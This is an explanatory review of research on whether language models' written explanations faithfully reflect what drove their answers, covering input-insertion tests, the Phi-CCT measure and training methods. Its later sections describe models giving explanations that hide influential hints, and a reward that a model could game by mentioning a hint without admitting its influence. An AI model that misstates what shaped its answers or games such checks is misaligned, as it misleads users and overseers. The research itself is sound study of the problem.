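To test for faithfulness, the researchers altered the input and checked whether the answer and the explanation changed together. This required judging explanations automatically, so they used simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps another model find the right answer. It is that model's accuracy with the input and the explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. An earlier study by Wiegreffe and colleagues used a similar measure. Human-written e-SNLI explanations scored 7.8 points there, while those of a model built like WT5 scored −0.9, slightly worse than no explanation.

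Both tests of the written explanations come from that study. One, feature importance agreement, checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input. It uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each word would affect an output, to rank the words by how much they matter for the answer. The researchers remove the top 10%, 20% or 30% and see whether the explanations get worse. They then remove the words that matter most for the explanation and measure the accuracy of the answers. If both outputs depend on the same parts of the input, each removal should do more damage than removing random words, as it did for RExC.

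The other test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numerical representation of the input and compares the noise levels at which answers and explanations break down. In an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, their own model had to say what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. With moderate noise it still answered "have fun", because "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". With more noise it no longer gave that answer, and its explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". RExC's answers and explanations on e-SNLI also broke down at the same noise level, a variance of about 25. Adding the noise to the selected snippets instead gave a similar result.

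Majumder and colleagues describe these as necessary conditions for faithfulness and say that no sufficient ones are known. Their slides go further and state that the explanations "are faithful", which the tests do not support. The model built like WT5 also passed both tests, though nothing in its design makes the answer depend on the explanation. Two separate networks, one answering and one explaining, might well pass too, because both would need the words "bicycle race" and both would fail once noise had made the sentence unreadable. Adding noise to the snippets is more informative, because it shows that the answer is affected by what passes through the knowledge steps. But a large disturbance can upset a network even if it normally makes little use of that information.

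A more direct test would keep the input fixed, swap in an explanation that supports a different answer, and see whether RExC changes its answer. RExC's design would allow this because the explanation has its own path into the final layer.

### Retraining with and without the rationale

The researchers evaluated the selected words and snippets using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For InfoCal, they had used DeYoung and colleagues' definitions, which measure changes in predicted probability. For RExC, they instead retrained the model on the altered inputs and measured the fall in accuracy. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by 45 percentage points when they removed the selected words, compared with 11 when they removed random words. It fell by 8 points when they kept only the selected words, compared with 31 when they kept only random words. The other four tasks show the same pattern.

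Retraining deals with the problem that a shortened text is unfamiliar to the original model, but the test then measures whether the selected words contain enough information to find the right answer, not whether the original model used them. Words that a person would pick should do well on this test regardless of what the original model relied on.

It also makes comparisons with earlier work unreliable. Majumder and colleagues write that RExC beats every model that DeYoung's team reported on both measures, but one set of figures is based on accuracy after retraining and the other on probabilities without it. The lead in comprehensiveness is tiny anyway. On e-SNLI, the best earlier score was 0.44.

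The results for the snippets are harder to understand. When a model was retrained without the selected snippets, accuracy on e-SNLI reportedly fell by 0.49. Yet the version of RExC trained with no background knowledge lost less than one percentage point. The retrained model must have lacked something that version had, perhaps the original sentences. If so, the test shows that the snippets are informative, but gives little evidence of how much RExC relies on them when it can also read the sentences.

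### Searching for contradictory explanations

Another way to alter the input is to search for a version that makes the model contradict itself. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023), which Camburu co-authored, improved on her group's earlier search method. Both methods keep the premise fixed and use a separate network, trained to generate hypotheses from explanations, to propose a hypothesis that might make the model contradict its first explanation.

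*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) described the original search, which created contradictions by deleting "not" and using handwritten sentence templates for e-SNLI. The new search also adds "not", swaps adjectives and adverbs for their opposites in ConceptNet, and replaces the last noun with an unrelated one. On the 220-million-parameter version of WT5, it found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI test cases in 40 minutes, while the old search found them for 2.19% in ten days.

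In one case, the premise describes a man riding a dirt bike through the air. For the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", WT5 predicted entailment, with the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike". For "The man is riding a motorbike", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". The two hypotheses mean practically the same thing, so the model's answer depended on something that neither explanation mentions.

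Higher-rated models were not always more consistent. On commonsense questions, WT5 had an e-ViL score of 55 and an older model, CAGE, had 43, but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of WT5's cases and 0.42% of CAGE's. On e-SNLI, however, a model called NILE was both rated higher than WT5 and more consistent, with contradictions found for 3.13% of NILE's cases.

Jang and colleagues also tried to reduce the contradictions with a method called KNOW. For each thing mentioned in the input, it takes the highest-weighted statement from ConceptNet, turns it into a sentence and appends it to the input. The share of e-SNLI cases with a contradiction fell from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5, which was not statistically significant. It fell significantly for NILE, from 3.13% to 2.42%, and for CAGE, from 0.42% to 0.11%. About a fifth of the contradictions in the models with added knowledge were new. *Adversarial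 Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) reports that external knowledge also made explanations more consistent for questions about images.

Jang's team did not test RExC, which uses knowledge differently, so these figures cannot be carried over to it. It is also unclear why the added statements help. For the dirt bike, one statement gave the model the fact it needed, that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. But in another case, NILE stopped claiming that a dog is a bird after receiving the statement that a dog is distinct from a cat. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model inferred that dogs differ from other animals too. Appending irrelevant statements as a control would help to show whether the knowledge mattered or just the change to the input.

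## Learning to explain from few human explanations or none: comparisons of training methods

WT5 and RExC learned from large sets of human-written explanations. These are expensive to collect, and most tasks have none even when they have plenty of labels. Yordanov and colleagues tested how well a model can learn to explain its predictions on a new task from only 50 explanations if it also trains on e-SNLI.

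### Transferring explanations from e-SNLI

Yordanov's team chose two new tasks, ComVE and WinoGrande. In WinoGrande, a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options. For example, the model has to choose "fields" or "forests" to complete a sentence about how geese prefer to nest in fields and not forests because predators are very visible in the ___. WinoGrande had no explanations, so the team wrote 250 of them, a dataset they call small-e-WinoGrande.

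The models all started from the same 220-million-parameter version of T5 but differed in which data they trained on and in what order. In the table, "labels" means the new task's labelled examples without explanations, a plus sign means the data were mixed, and the ratings are e-ViL scores.

| Method | Training stages | WinoGrande: rating / accuracy | ComVE: rating / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | e-SNLI + labels + 50 explanations | 28.3 / 53.6 | 40.2 / 82.8 |
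| M2 | e-SNLI + labels, then 50 explanations | 44.1 / 56.0 | 40.6 / 80.6 |
| M3 | e-SNLI, then labels + 50 explanations | 29.6 / 54.6 | 38.6 / 85.5 |
| M4 | e-SNLI, then labels, then 50 explanations | 41.9 / 58.2 | 48.5 / 86.5 |
| New task only, mixed | Labels + 50 explanations | 35.9 / 57.2 | 27.7 / 83.1 |
| New task only, staged | Labels, then 50 explanations | 34.7 / 59.7 | 31.4 / 87.8 |
| WT5, mixed | e-SNLI with and without explanations + labels | 8.3 / 58.0 | 23.9 / 76.2 |
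| WT5, staged | e-SNLI with and without explanations, then labels | 8.7 / 60.2 | 28.9 / 85.7 |

Without any explanations for WinoGrande, transfer from e-SNLI almost completely failed. When one of the WT5 models had to decide whether a red or a blue car was expensive, its explanation was "Red is a different color than blue." That would be a reasonable explanation of a contradiction in e-SNLI, but it doesn't explain the model's choice here. Adding the 50 explanations helped a lot, and e-SNLI then helped too. On ComVE, M4 scored 48.5, while the best model trained on that task alone scored 31.4.

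M2 and M4, which end with a separate stage on the 50 explanations, have the highest ratings on both tasks. A likely reason is that without this stage, explanations make up too little of the training data. In M3's last stage on WinoGrande, the 50 explanations are mixed with about 39,000 examples that have only a label, so about one example in 800 has an explanation. But a separate stage doesn't always help. On ComVE, M2 scored only 0.4 points above M1, and the models that weren't trained on e-SNLI gained little or nothing from the separate stage. Yordanov and colleagues also point out that M2 and M4 were more accurate on WinoGrande than M1 and M3, so being better at the task itself may account for part of the difference in ratings.

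The WinoGrande ratings are hard to interpret because accuracy was so close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test questions had been filtered to make them difficult. Suppose that M4, which had 58.2% accuracy, solved some questions and guessed at random on the rest. It would then have solved about 16% of the questions, and nearly three quarters of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses. Raters judged the explanations for those answers too. There were also only 100 test cases per task.

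On ComVE, the models were much more accurate, but the researchers found that each of their correct explanations either repeated the sensible statement or negated the nonsensical one. For instance, a model explained why fire burns you rather than cools you by writing "The fire will burn you if you touch it." The rating form excluded restatements as valid explanations, yet annotators marked M4's explanations as too trivial only 2.9% of the time. M4's score of 48.5 therefore probably overstates how much it explained.

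### SparseFit: updating a small part of the model

Yordanov's methods still need thousands of labels, and they update every parameter. In *SPARSEFIT*, Solano, Camburu and colleagues (2023) used 48 examples, each with a label and an explanation, and updated only selected parts of the model. They trained T5-large to write a label, then "because", then an explanation. They repeated each experiment on 60 splits of the data, since results from so few examples depend heavily on which ones are chosen.

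The researchers tried 62 choices of which parameters to update. Their preferred choice, which covers 6.84% of the parameters, consists of the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, and the "query" parameters, which help determine which other words the network draws on when it processes a given word. Across four tasks, this version averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. The explanations from full fine-tuning also scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations, at 67.7 compared with 63.7.

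Human raters, however, scored SparseFit higher, with an average of 42.1 against 36.9 for full fine-tuning. I would not put much weight on that lead, because it came from 30 explanations per task and only two annotators, one of them an author. The two gave different ratings to 181 of the 600 explanations in the study. The more solid finding is that about half of the explanations did not justify the answer, whichever parts of the model the researchers updated.

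One of the less successful choices, updating only the output layer, is more informative about how answers and explanations relate. T5 labelled 86.7% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, slightly more than with full fine-tuning, but its explanations scored zero. It usually stopped after the label. Solano and colleagues suggest that T5 was falling back on its earlier training, which had included natural language inference without explanations. The result fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' warning that labelling and explaining may be separate skills, but it does not prove this, since T5 may have stopped early only because of that earlier training.

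### Few examples on unfamiliar data

Both of these studies tested models on the same kind of data that the few explanations came from. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on one dataset and tested them on 19 others, including fact-checking and the detection of false statements in summaries. A T5-large model trained on 64 e-SNLI examples per label, chosen partly for the quality of their explanations, got an average human rating of 67.9 on three of the new datasets, and the same model trained on all of e-SNLI got 67.8. OLMo-7B, a larger language model, did worse with the full dataset. Its rating was 64.3 after training on 128 examples per label but 40.8 after training on all of e-SNLI, perhaps because such long training on one task made it forget more general skills.

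T5 trained on all of e-SNLI had the highest automatic score across all 19 datasets. But OLMo trained on e-SNLI, and both models trained on the fact-checking dataset e-FEVER, scored higher with few training examples than with the full dataset. Yang and colleagues also report that models that predicted labels more accurately tended to give better explanations. This is partly because the automatic score compares each explanation with the correct label, so an explanation that supports a wrong answer will usually score badly.

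### Testing faithfulness by inserting a word

Large language models have since made the shortage of human explanations much less important. According to the abstract of Camburu's talk for King's College London NLP, they "can readily generate" explanations on request, and the talk then addresses whether those explanations are faithful. Human-written examples help little in judging faithfulness, because they do not describe how any model works.

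Researchers can change the input and see what happens, as in the example of Jordan, who *secretly* stayed late. In 2023, Pepa Atanasova, Camburu and others introduced a test of this kind, which counts an explanation as unfaithful if it omits an inserted word that changed the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example from a 72-billion-parameter model. The text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The explanation doesn't mention "greyish", and few people would guess that the word mattered.

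The original test has a loophole. A model that repeats the whole question in every explanation will always mention the inserted word and get a perfect score. Phi-CCT, a measure that Siegel and colleagues introduced, closes it by also counting insertions that did *not* change the answer. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the insertion changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. Here is an invented set of 100 insertions:

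| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Insertion did not change the answer | 15 | 35 |

To calculate the correlation, multiply the two cells where the explanation is right to mention or omit the insertion, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

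Phi-CCT = (40 × 35 − 10 × 15) / √(50 × 50 × 55 × 45) = 1,250 / 2,487 ≈ 0.50

A score of 1 means the model's explanations mention insertions exactly when they matter, and a score around 0 means that whether an explanation mentions an insertion is unrelated to whether the insertion had an influence. The original test would use only the top row and give 80%.

Phi-CCT also depends on how often insertions change the answer. If the model still mentions 80% of the influential insertions and 30% of the others, but only one insertion in ten is influential, its score drops from 0.50 to 0.31. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the share of influential insertions is similar.

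### Rewarding a model for disclosing what changed its answer

Cheah and colleagues turned this test into a training method. Some insertions were random adverbs or adjectives, placed by grammatical rules and then screened by a language model for naturalness. Others were hints in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." They selected the data so that half of the insertions changed the model's answer.

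The model receives each altered question along with the answer it gave, and writes 16 explanations. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that influenced the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, compares the 16 rewards and makes the higher-reward explanations more likely. This training needs no human-written explanations.

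The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. They then tested them on unseen questions from the same two datasets and on two new ones, ComVE and StrategyQA. These are the Phi-CCT scores before and after training, from the paper's appendix:

| Insertion | Model | Same datasets: before / after | New datasets: before / after |
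|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.048 / 0.536 | −0.073 / 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.210 / 0.404 | 0.069 / 0.093 |
| Biased hint | Llama | 0.038 / 0.664 | 0.012 / 0.246 |
| Biased hint | Qwen | 0.058 / 0.607 | 0.048 / 0.691 |

The improvement is large on familiar datasets. Cheah and colleagues also describe the transfer to new datasets as consistent, but it was consistent only for hints, while the scores for random words stayed close to zero.

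Hints may work better because a hint names an answer, and the model can see both the hint and its own answer when it writes the explanation. It could do well by mentioning the teacher whenever the two match, without any access to what influenced it. Readers would still get a useful warning, but the model would have inferred it from the text, as an outside observer could. A random word gives the model no answer to compare with its own. The researchers did not test whether the model used this shortcut.

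Transfer between the two kinds of insertion, random words and hints, was weak. The best result, for Llama, was 0.178. According to the paper's text, this score came from a model trained on random words and tested with hints, which the researchers took as a sign that it had learned an abstract rule about disclosing influences. The appendix, however, lists 0.178 for the model trained on hints and tested with random words. The model trained on random words and tested with hints scored 0.057, barely above the untrained model's 0.038. Unless the appendix is wrong, little evidence remains for an abstract rule.

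### What the reward does not check

A model could game such a simple reward, and Cheah and colleagues checked for some obvious ways of doing so. Because half of the insertions are influential, a model that always or never mentions them earns an average reward of only 0.5. The trained models did not copy more of the question when they correctly mentioned an insertion. But their explanations got shorter, especially when they left the insertion out, which the researchers describe as a "risk-averse" strategy.

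A more serious problem is that an explanation can mention something without admitting that it influenced the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a colleague's hint changed Qwen's answer about whether a cyclist is fixing his bike from "no" to "maybe". The trained model explained that the text does not mention any repairs, then added that the colleague's answer is correct. This explanation earned the full reward, although a reader would conclude that the model had reasoned independently and happened to agree with the colleague. The detection method matches forms of the inserted word, so it accepts cases like this one and misses disclosures that use a synonym.

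The influence labels are another weak point because the researchers determined which insertions changed the answer only once, before training, and training can alter the model's answers as well as its explanations. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the answers shifting towards the old labels. They did not measure this shift or any loss of accuracy, and nobody rated how convincing the new explanations were.

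### Does it take reinforcement learning?

Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. The paper's text gives the same hint scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, but the appendix lists them under reinforcement learning. Several of Llama's supervised scores also differ between the text and the appendix. Qwen's scores are clearer, with a correlation between its predictions and the actual influence of 0.552 for random words and 0.592 for hints. When explaining their answers, however, the supervised models often failed to mention influences they could detect. The researchers conclude that supervised training teaches models to detect influences, while reinforcement learning teaches them to disclose those influences in their explanations.

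This comparison changes two things at once, because the supervised models were trained only to answer yes or no, not to write explanations. Supervised training does better when the examples are explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blanked out each word of an input in turn to find the one that most affected the model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. On tweets, the share of cases in which removing the named word changed the answer rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The final rate is still low, but the improvement partly carried over to other tasks and styles of explanation.

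Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, combined the two approaches on models with up to 235 billion parameters. They had one model write out its reasoning and answer a question that included a hint, then asked a second model to predict from that reasoning what the first would answer without the hint. This is a stricter check than word matching, since the second model could not infer from a remark that a colleague is correct that the answer had changed. When the reasoning failed the check, the first model rewrote it to admit the hint's influence and was then trained on the new version. The second model's score for detecting the influence of hints rose by about 35 points, and rewriting was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The improvement did not extend to hints that argued against an answer.

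Models can also improve their explanations without any training. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) had a model give an answer and explain it. They then showed it the five input words that mattered most for its answer and asked it to revise the explanation, up to three times. In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of influential insertions that the explanations left out fell from 54.8% to 36.0%. It fell almost as far, to 37.2%, when the model picked the five words itself, but only to 47.6% with free-form self-criticism.

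These figures come from the original insertion test, which does not penalize mentioning irrelevant words, and the explanations grew longer with each revision. Length alone cannot explain the improvement, because free-form criticism produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement. Still, a Phi-CCT score would show whether the revised explanations single out the words that mattered or just mention more words. Cheah's models became more selective as their explanations got shorter, so the two methods may improve different things.

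Prompting can also make explanations look better while making them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models that were asked to explain an answer by editing the input so that the answer would change. When the prompt used rationales to guide the model, the edits were smaller and agreed better with the evidence people had marked, but they were less likely to change the model's answer.
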